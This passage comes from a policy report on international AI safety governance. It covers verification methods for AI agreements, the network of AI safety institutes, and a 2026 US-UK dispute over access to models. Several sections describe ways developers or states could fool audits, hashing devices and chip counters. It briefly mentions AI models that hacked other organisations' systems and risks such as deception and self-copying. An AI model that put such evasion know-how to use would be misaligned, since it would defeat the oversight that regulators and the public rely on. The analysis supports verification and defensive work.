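The signatories wanted a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" to pay for basic safety research and for verification methods that protect commercial and state secrets. States could use these methods to check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards promised in its safety case are in place. In the future, they might also check other states' declarations of large training runs and whether those states enforce the safety assurance framework at home.

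The signatories are slightly inconsistent about who should fund the research. In the summary that opens the official text, IDAIS names governments and philanthropists, to keep the research independent. The detailed proposal adds corporations, which would bring in far more money but would also let companies finance the methods that others use to check them.

The official text sets no exact size for the funds. The target of a third comes from the version Gardels published. The figure dates from October 2023, when leading researchers asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). A week later, the scientists at Ditchley Park asked the same of leading developers, and asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research "in at least the same proportion" (IDAIS, 2023).

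The scientists have continued to call for verification. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*).

### Repeating a test, auditing a company, checking a state

People use "verification" for several activities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold. It finds that laws and policies often treat the two together. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, to cover how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and whether its safety tests were done properly.

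The developer of Heron, the fictional coding model from the previous section, reports that Heron broke into a simulated network in four of ten attempts. If a second laboratory repeats the test and also gets about four, the score is probably sound. But the laboratory cannot tell whether the developer withheld bad results from other tests, or whether customers use a different version of the model, so somebody has to audit the developer to find out.

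Even a perfect audit would not show a foreign government whether Heron's home country is training a more dangerous model in a military data centre. Checking a state's compliance is much harder, because the state itself may be helping to hide the violation.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared models were developed as claimed and that their test results are true. They also have to confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Repeating a test helps confirm only the test results.

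The Venice signatories named three families of methods:

| Method | Claims it can check | Access it needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | A developer's tests, safeguards and working practices | Staff, records, internal systems and unreleased models | In use, but not in the most demanding form |
| Software audit trails | Whether the declared work explains what a data centre did | The data centre's cables, its stored data and a secure place to rerun the work | Designs and early pilots |
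| Mechanisms on chips | Where a chip is, how much it has computed and which program it ran | The chip's hardware and built-in software | Location checks are close to ready; most others need years of development |

### Third-party audits

Auditors can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face hack as an example, because it happened long before the final version of the model existed. Many risks also depend on the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo therefore recommends "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo is an evaluator and hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the idea.

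Leaders of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators in September 2026. More than 100 people then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks every frontier company to admit several evaluator organisations. The letter says that evaluators should keep full control of what they publish, and that no frontier company should own them or tie their pay to their findings.

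OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

A company can cheat an audit by hiding records or by picking lenient auditors, and rules can only partly prevent the second. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's independence standard because its employment check misses auditors' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. An auditor who wants access to a company's next model also has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even after disclosing that interest.

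Developers don't want outsiders to copy their models, and evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls the first double-blind AI evaluations, which use "cryptographically secure environments" (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). If the method works, it could make audits acceptable to companies that now refuse them.

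An audit would have to go much further to catch a determined cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the top level, auditors would inspect facilities at short notice, destroy sample chips to examine them, and monitor continuously for deception. This level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to a passage quoted in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Governments would probably need it if they suspected a state of helping the company to cheat.

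### Software audit trails

An audit trail is a record of what a computer system did. A company can edit its own records, so inspectors need a way to detect changes without full access to them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method based on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The method has three steps:

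1. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world compute a hash of everything that passes through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company has to send the matching data to a secure facility that both sides accept.
3. The facility reruns the work and checks whether the model really produces those outputs from those inputs. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

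Inspectors can detect falsified records by checking a small random sample. If a company has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of catching the company, whether it has a million records or a trillion. A single false record among billions would almost certainly go undetected, so the method is better at exposing large secret projects than isolated messages.

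Cheats could try to smuggle information past the hashes, for example in the exact timing of data packets or in packet fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers. The proposed device would therefore change the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. This would stop the company from sending the results of a secret project out through the monitored cables, but the company could still run the project inside the data centre. Somebody would also have to guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters.

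Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Rerunning the work is a separate problem, because AI models do not always give exactly the same output twice, and a cheat could hide information in the differences.

Other audit trails would cover training. A developer could regularly save copies of the unfinished model and a record of the data used to train it. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training to check whether they lead from one copy to the next. Ansari rates this as needing more research. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code and data to fool such partial checks.

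Some practical work has begun. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. The Venice signatories asked for this kind of hostile testing. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so its optimism about the field should be treated with some caution.

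### Mechanisms on chips

Ansari assesses 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware, some of them built into the chips, and finds that the ones treaties would need most are the least mature.

Checking a chip's location is among the easier forms of verification. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. An owner can slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, according to estimates cited by Ansari. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends such checks for American export controls and suggests that they could also be used to test methods for future AI agreements. The checks would detect violations but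 could not enforce the rules by themselves.

Measuring how much a chip has computed is harder, and inspectors would need to know this if an agreement limited the size of training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. Two alternatives have been proposed, but neither exists as a working product. One is to spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of its area. The other is to put a separate guard processor next to the chip, in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it.

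Chips can also run a program in a protected area and certify which program ran. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test and got the result it reported, without revealing the model. But the versions Ansari examined did not work across many chips, and developers train frontier models on thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into an older Intel technology of this type.

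Even with accurate chips, a developer could get around a limit on training by copying abilities from a larger model or by giving a smaller model more computing time when it answers questions.

Trust may be an even bigger obstacle. Nvidia is an American company, and Chinese inspectors would have to believe that its chips report accurately, and Chinese data centre operators that the chips contain no secret off-switch. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a design that does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

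Chip mechanisms would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the chips would have become common between late 2031 and 2034. The method depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this may not last.

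### Finding hidden data centres

Audits, audit trails and chip mechanisms all work only if inspectors know where the computers are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at how small a data centre must be to escape notice. One with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container.

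These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure for satellite detection comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But one of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring clusters as small as 16 chips.

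Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only about 15% of the total in particular data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

States also have older verification methods, which the Venice signatories did not list. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence services. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors could also start visiting data centres now. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, so government permission is at least part of what is missing.

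Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon a full verification system could work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford research group led by the Venice signatory Robert Trager, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think verification is achievable, but expect that cheats could get around chip and network methods until there is "substantial progress" in research. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which may be the hardest part.

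### What the network contributes

The network's joint exercises were about repeating tests. The guidance of July 2026 goes a little further by calling for third-party evaluators to keep records that others can check, which should make the testing part of an audit more reliable. But it gives nobody a right to enter a company, interview its staff or see its internal records. The members' main publications do not cover checking whether a state keeps its promises.

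In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Holz in *Who checks what AI can do?*, outsiders had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". Better testing methods alone would not have changed this, because outsiders lacked access.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give AI safety institutes powers the existing network does not have. The institutes would oversee compulsory audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and its management, and the institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable.

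The network could help with research much sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes fund the development of verification methods and join pilot projects, which would suit technical bodies with no power to regulate. But China is not a member, and Chinese officials might not trust a device that only the network's members had built and tested. The Venice signatories wanted international teams to develop and attack such methods together for this reason.

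### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese researchers and staff from several of the network's institutes have already worked together on a research agenda. The agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out in July 2026, after a two-day meeting that Singapore organised in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. All four founders of the scientists' dialogues sat on the steering committee, as did Xue Lan, who had been in Venice.

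The contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese contributors include researchers at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and two from CAICT, a state research academy. Nobody from CAISI, the American institute, is listed. Everyone contributed as an individual, so none of these organisations has formally agreed to anything.

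The Consensus chapter on verification uses the word in the engineering sense of "assessing if the system works as specified", which is closer to testing a model than to checking a government's promises. Some of the other priorities in the Consensus are closer to the Venice proposal. They include secure infrastructure for evaluations, and ways to verify human oversight when a developer has handed much of the oversight to other AI systems. The Consensus also makes auditability one of ten principles for managing AI agents.

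They call their agenda a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they hope it will influence research funding. The agenda is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can still agree on technical priorities while their governments compete, but agreeing on what to study is much easier than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

### How far is $11 million from a third?

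The network's members and their partners announced "more than $11 million" for research at the launch in San Francisco. Besides the pledges from three governments and the Knight Foundation, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists jointly finance, and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network. The pledges total $11.27 million counting only the first year of South Korea's four-year commitment, and $16.67 million counting all four years.

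The $11.27 million in pledges was for research on synthetic content, which can help people verify where a picture came from, but not whether a developer's safety claims are true. Even if all of it had gone to the Venice funds, it would have been a third of annual AI research spending only if worldwide spending were about $34 million.

The real total is far higher, but nobody knows it exactly, partly because AI companies use the same data centres for research and for serving customers. As a starting point, the Singapore Consensus projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the output of a top-30 national economy, which means roughly $500 billion or more. Most of this probably pays for buildings and equipment, so the table uses three guesses for the share that counts as research.

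| Assumed research share of $500 billion | Research spending | One third of it | How many times the launch pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | $8.3 billion | about 740 |
| 10% | $50 billion | $16.7 billion | about 1,480 |
| 25% | $125 billion | $41.7 billion | about 3,700 |

The comparison is rough, because the pledges date from 2024, when AI investment was lower. It also leaves out the institutes' own budgets and other public grants. But even if each of the ten members spent $100 million a year on its institute and all of it counted towards the target, the total of $1 billion would be 12% of the amount needed in the lowest case and 6% in the middle one.

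The Ditchley Park formula was about how developers divide their budgets, so companies' own safety research could close some of the gap. That research would not count under the version in Noema, which requires the money to go through independent funds. Under that version, governments and donors would have to raise billions of dollars a year to pay for researchers whom the world's richest companies also want to hire.

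Verification could start with much less money. By the estimates above, a network of servers for locating chips would cost under $1 million, and a few engineers could build a first device for hashing a data centre's traffic in a few months. The sum announced in San Francisco was more than ten times the cost of the servers. A shortage of money therefore explains why no fund has come close to a third of AI research spending, but it doesn't explain why governments have done so little to test the cheaper methods.

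## Did the Venice statement influence the network at all?

No direct evidence shows that the Venice statement influenced the network. Nearly every idea that the network's founding texts share with the statement had already appeared in a government document by May 2024, and the ideas specific to Venice did not reach the network. A few people were involved in both, so some private influence is possible, but their later work shows little sign of it.

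Four things would count as evidence of influence: an idea from the Venice statement that first appears in the network's texts after September 2024, unusual wording found in both, an official who cites the statement, and people who could have carried the proposals into the network. A citation would be close to proof, while the presence of such people would show only that influence was possible.

### Did anything from Venice appear in November?

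The Seoul Statement of Intent is too short for a fair comparison, and governments agreed on a longer text the next day. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). All ten future members of the network took part, but China did not.

The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025.

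The table shows where the main ideas from Venice stood before and after the meeting.

| Idea in the Venice statement | Government texts, May 2024 | Network's texts, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Ministers plan to identify them | Risk tolerance "can be defined in advance" |
| Outside checks on developers | "Credible external evaluations" | Assessments that third parties can repeat |
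| Monitoring after release | Monitoring of AI harms as a possible step | Included |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring of incidents as a possible step | Absent |
| Safety cases | Absent | Absent |
| Registration, tripwires, contingency plans | Absent | Absent |
| Verification between states | Absent | Absent |

The members' main additions in November were joint testing exercises and a promise to involve countries at every level of development. Both can be explained without the Venice statement, because in May the ministers had already planned to write testing guidelines together, asked for tests that suit different cultures and languages, and made inclusivity one of their three themes.

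The closest match is a single clause in the joint statement on risk assessment, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives "interaction with other deployed systems" as one reason to keep monitoring AI after release. The Venice signatories had given much the same reason two months earlier, when they warned that interacting AI systems could create unpredicted risks. Neither Seoul text mentions this. But the Network's wording differs from the Venice statement's, and anyone who had watched companies connect AI systems to one another could have had the same thought.

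Thresholds are a harder test of the statement's influence, because governments and scientists both wanted them. In May the ministers promised to work on proposals, and in September the scientists also called for thresholds, but the network's members have still not published any common ones. The Venice statement does not seem to have sped up governments' work, even on a task they had set themselves.

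If any of the dialogues influenced governments, it was more likely Beijing than Venice. The ministers' list of severe risks closely resembles the red lines the scientists had agreed on in Beijing ten weeks earlier, including self-copying, deception and help with weapons of mass destruction. But Britain had planned to test models for deception and replication since November 2023, so the scientists and the ministers may both have drawn on older work.

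### Shared words and citations

Neither of the two texts that the members adopted in San Francisco contains the terms "red line", "tripwire", "safety case" or "global public good". "Threshold" does appear, but the ministers had already used it in May.

The joint statement also lists its sources: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent, work by the OECD and the G7, and the safety commitments companies made at Seoul. It does not name IDAIS, which could at most be one of the "other relevant initiatives" at the end of the list.

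The scientists were more open about what they had borrowed from governments and companies. In the Venice statement, IDAIS credits the two government summits with creating the institutes. The signatories also write that their thresholds build on "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities.

British ministers traced the process to their own summit. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, told the House of Commons in May 2024 that the Seoul summit had "built on the legacy" of Bletchley, according to Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A search of parliamentary records, mostly British, found no mention of IDAIS, but the records of other network members could contain one. The lack of a mention is also weak evidence against influence, because governments often use advice without saying where they got it, and Western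 officials may have preferred not to credit a text signed by people who advise the Chinese government.

The ITU, a United Nations agency, has come closest to an official acknowledgement, writing that the statements from Track II talks "have informed" later official negotiations. It gives the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements as examples, but not the Venice one, and does not identify a negotiation that they changed. Its source is a 2025 paper on dialogues between the United States and China, whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement, so the agency was partly repeating the organisers' own view.

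### People in both circles

Yoshua Bengio had the most prominent double role, as a founder of the dialogues and chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report has a recognised place in the network's work because, according to the UK government, the governments at Seoul intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. The report would have been an obvious way for Bengio to put the Venice proposals in front of the network's members, had he wanted to.

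But Bengio did not control the report alone. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The rules call for an open process based on evidence and let dissenters record their views. Bengio had also held the post since 2023, so the report's standing with governments does not come from Venice. The panel may matter more as a meeting place. Britain drew nominees from the countries it had invited to Bletchley, including China.

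The link through Singapore is more direct. Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore's AI Safety Institute signed both the Beijing and the Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed the Venice statement. Both could have raised the proposals with other members of the network.

They also knew some of those members before Venice. AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024* (2024) describes a panel in Singapore on 31 May 2024 that Ong moderated, where Lam spoke alongside Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute. Ong concluded that voluntary commitments were just as important as legislation. That view is closer to the network's approach than to the Venice statement, which Ong signed three months later and which would have required developers to prove their systems safe.

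Singapore's next agreement is rough evidence of what the two signatories brought back from Venice. In November 2024 Britain and Singapore agreed to cooperate on AI safety, with IMDA and Lam's institute among the bodies involved. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* lists four areas: research, international norms and standards, exchange of knowledge between the institutes, and testing. None of the four is about emergencies. If the two signatories argued for contingency plans or incident reporting, the agreement did not include them, even though the signatories' own organisations were to carry it out.

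Other signatories had more technical contacts. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Karine Perset, then acting head of the OECD's AI division, signed the Ditchley Park statement but not the Venice one. The network's members name the OECD among their sources, but that does not establish whether Perset passed on anything from the dialogues.

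### What the organisers claim

The boldest claim in the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, came from Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders, who said governments had used the dialogues' statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations. Zhang named only China's government and none of the policies. The press release announced the Venice statement, so Zhang must have meant the statements from the two earlier dialogues.

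The claim is most plausible for China. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", and met senior officials again in Shanghai in 2025. The New York Times also reported the Beijing briefing, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*. In Venice the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, most of whom IDAIS does not name. The two whom the Times named, Mary Robinson and Fu Ying, had left government. Apart from the Singaporeans, the serving officials whom the dialogues are known to have reached worked for China, which is not in the network.

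An official also risks little by showing enthusiasm at a meeting. Even people who favour such talks warn against expecting too much from them. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide co-written by Fynn Heide, who now directs the Safe AI Forum, advises organisers to make sure participants understand "the limits of each other's influence". Otherwise they may lose trust in a colleague whose employer does the opposite of what the colleague said. A sceptic would add that these meetings attract people who already worry about extreme risks, so governments can learn little from their agreement about what rival governments would accept.

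Gardels takes the opposite view, arguing that because AI companies have money and governments have security worries, only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can restore the balance. The argument has some force, but not every signatory was disinterested, since Anthropic and Zhipu employed two of them. Some patience is reasonable, because the Pugwash conferences started slowly and the Venice statement is little more than two years old.

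### Simpler explanations for the network

The governments' dealings with each other explain the network well enough, even if the scientists had no influence on it. CSIS calls the network "a logical next step" after a series of bilateral agreements. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Britain on cooperation between their institutes and opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on evaluation tools. Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France.

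Officials also had other places to discuss AI with experts. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies run a forum for high-level officials from seven governments, all now in the network. The forum had held 29 dialogues by March 2026. An idea about testing or standards could have reached the members through this forum as easily as through Venice.

Think tanks were writing advice specifically for the San Francisco meeting. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended prioritising standards, information sharing and evaluations. They especially wanted a common view of what a company's safety framework should contain. To their knowledge, only three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had published one, although many more had promised to.

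Some of their advice overlaps with the Venice proposals. They suggested that the institutes share definitions of an AI incident, which would carry little risk, and that the network might later act as a clearing house for sensitive information. They also pointed out that NIST, the American institute's parent agency, had listed "incident response and recovery plans" among the subjects that urgently needed standards. So even if the members had started work on contingency plans in San Francisco, the idea could have come from the American government.

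Adan and colleagues also proposed a secretariat and three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, and others could join as associates or observers. This would let selected Chinese researchers, universities or technical organisations take part even if the United States and its allies did not want the Chinese government to. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), published in the same month as the Venice statement, likewise included China in one of its three models for joint work on standards.

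The members did work on evaluations, as their advisers had suggested, but the institutes were already doing that. They left incidents aside and kept the network to ten members, without China. Beyond testing, they thus took up little more of the advice written for this meeting than of the Venice statement. The two sources of advice were not entirely separate, since Oliver Guest, one of the three authors, had worked with Heide to write the guide to AI dialogues.

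### Influence through Chinese experts

The dialogues may have helped the network's members by keeping their experts in touch with Chinese colleagues, though this help would not appear in the members' texts. Lam met leading Chinese scientists at both the Beijing and Venice dialogues, and the network offers no regular contact of that kind.

A workshop in Singapore on 3 December 2024 shows how such contacts can work. Less than two weeks after the network's launch, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries. According to Concordia AI's summary (2024), some participants wanted early-warning systems, including shared environments for testing models. The summary also recommends setting thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and having national governments handle incident reporting while countries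 define red lines together.

These are close to the Venice proposals, but the participants also discussed a problem that the Venice signatories had not addressed: companies will hide incidents if regulators punish every company that reports one. The summary therefore suggests rewards for openness, such as better access to capital, and penalties for companies that fail to report. But the organisers kept the speakers anonymous, and participants did not have to endorse the whole summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official from a member institute agreed with any of it. The research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* is firmer evidence of contact, because it lists Chinese researchers and staff of several institutes among its contributors.

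Contact with Chinese experts is useful to the members only if those experts can influence their own government. In February 2025, China launched a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) says the association brings together leading experts but still faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

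The Safe AI Forum is still working on the emergency proposals. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, invites fellows to help the organisation draft standards for reporting incidents, procedures for joint investigations and protocols for managing a crisis. The Venice signatories left these details open in 2024.

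## Why did governments prefer national institutes to an international emergency body?

Governments chose national institutes in 2023 mostly because each could set one up without first agreeing with others on what to forbid. That does not explain why the network's members still have no joint emergency arrangements, since the Venice signatories had asked for both national institutes and an international body. The more likely reason is that most of the leading developers outside China are American companies, and since 2025 the American government has openly refused to give an international body a say over them.

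No government has published a full account of its reasons, but officials have said a lot about them in speeches and to reporters. Their remarks support several explanations, none of which fully explains the preference by itself.

### Speed and cost

A government can create an institute by announcing one and hiring staff. Britain opened its institute a week after Sunak's announcement, with a team that was already at work. A year later, in the week of the San Francisco launch, the British and American institutes released early findings on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TIME. They had examined the model before its release, and both found that testers could routinely get around its safeguards.

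International organisations take longer to set up than national institutes. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. At that pace, a body proposed at the Bletchley summit would start work in the middle of 2027. It would also need a budget and a staff that all its members accepted.

Speed is a reason to begin with institutes, but it doesn't justify stopping there. More than two years have passed since the Venice statement, and some of what its signatories wanted, such as a shared list of emergency contacts, would cost very little.

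### Access to models and secrets

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, and developers answer first to the state where they are based. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which was one of Britain's reasons in 2023 for placing its institute inside government. Shortly before the network's launch, the American institute likewise set up a task force with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. Those departments seem very unlikely to move such work to an organisation with foreign staff.

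In 2026 the American government began to control access to frontier AI models more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which outside organisations could use their strongest cybersecurity models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now making this choice (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

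The need for secrecy is a strong argument against sharing unreleased models or classified tests, but a much weaker one against sharing warnings. If the American government had known that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare portal, it could have told Australia without revealing anything about how the model worked.

### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned how much it depended on American goodwill. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Leading companies had let AISI test their models before release, but always voluntarily.

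Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it announced that month as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the American government to include more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

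A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said American testers should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The request may not have been the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of reports in the Telegraph and Politico, places the request before Anthropic's restriction. Stan and Kelly describe the model as already withheld when Politico's story appeared. These accounts could both be true if the White House had made its request privately some time before the story.

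The official's security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in government systems, and any government would want to repair its own first. But British systems have flaws too, and going second left Britain less time to repair them. The White House had asked only for a delay, but if a company releases its model as soon as the American review ends, British testers can no longer influence the decision to release it.

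Withholding the models from an ally may also have done little to keep them secure. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models" (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had confirmed the change by then, so these accounts all rest on the Telegraph's reporting.

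The White House cut off the British testers by asking the companies, which did not object, according to Kommersant. It needed no law to do this, and it broke no rule of the network, because the members never promised each other access to models. Britain coordinates the network, but no public account describes the network as helping to settle the dispute. A British minister settled it by lobbying an allied government, and a smaller member such as Kenya might not have succeeded.

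The network partly avoided this problem in its first two joint exercises, because anyone can download Llama and Gemma, two of the three models the members tested. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their strongest models for download, so members other than the United States can test them before release only as long as the American government does not object. The EU is better placed than Britain, because EU law lets the Commission evaluate models that companies want to sell there.

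An international emergency body would have done no better than AISI if its access had also been voluntary. It would have needed a right of access under a treaty that the United States had agreed to. The dispute shows why other countries might want such a right and why they are unlikely to get it soon. The American government already has the access it needs and would gain little from promising it to others.

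### A science with little to enforce

When Sunak announced the British institute in October 2023, he said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The institute was meant to build that understanding first.

The network's work supports this argument. Its first exercise produced different scores for the same model, and in February 2026 NIST still described the members' agreement on automated tests as a "preliminary consensus". An international inspector would therefore have had little firm basis for enforcing a limit.

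However, the American government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 without waiting for better science. The immature science also does not explain the lack of contingency plans, which are most useful when nobody can predict what will go wrong.

### Rivalry with China

American politicians already treated AI as a contest with China when the network began. In a recorded message for the San Francisco launch, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. A day earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Trump also argued at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever masters the technology first wins, according to Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels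 with climate change in UN address*.

Rivalry explains why China is not in the network. It is a weaker explanation for the network's lack of emergency arrangements, which the ten members could have made among themselves. Rivalry could explain why they did not agree to pauses or tripwires, which would have bound them but left Chinese developers free. It does not explain the lack of incident reporting, because a member could tell Canada about an intrusion without helping China catch up.

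Rivals have also built institutions together before. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA in 1957, during an arms race. China has proposed an AI organisation of its own.

### Fear of slowing industry at home

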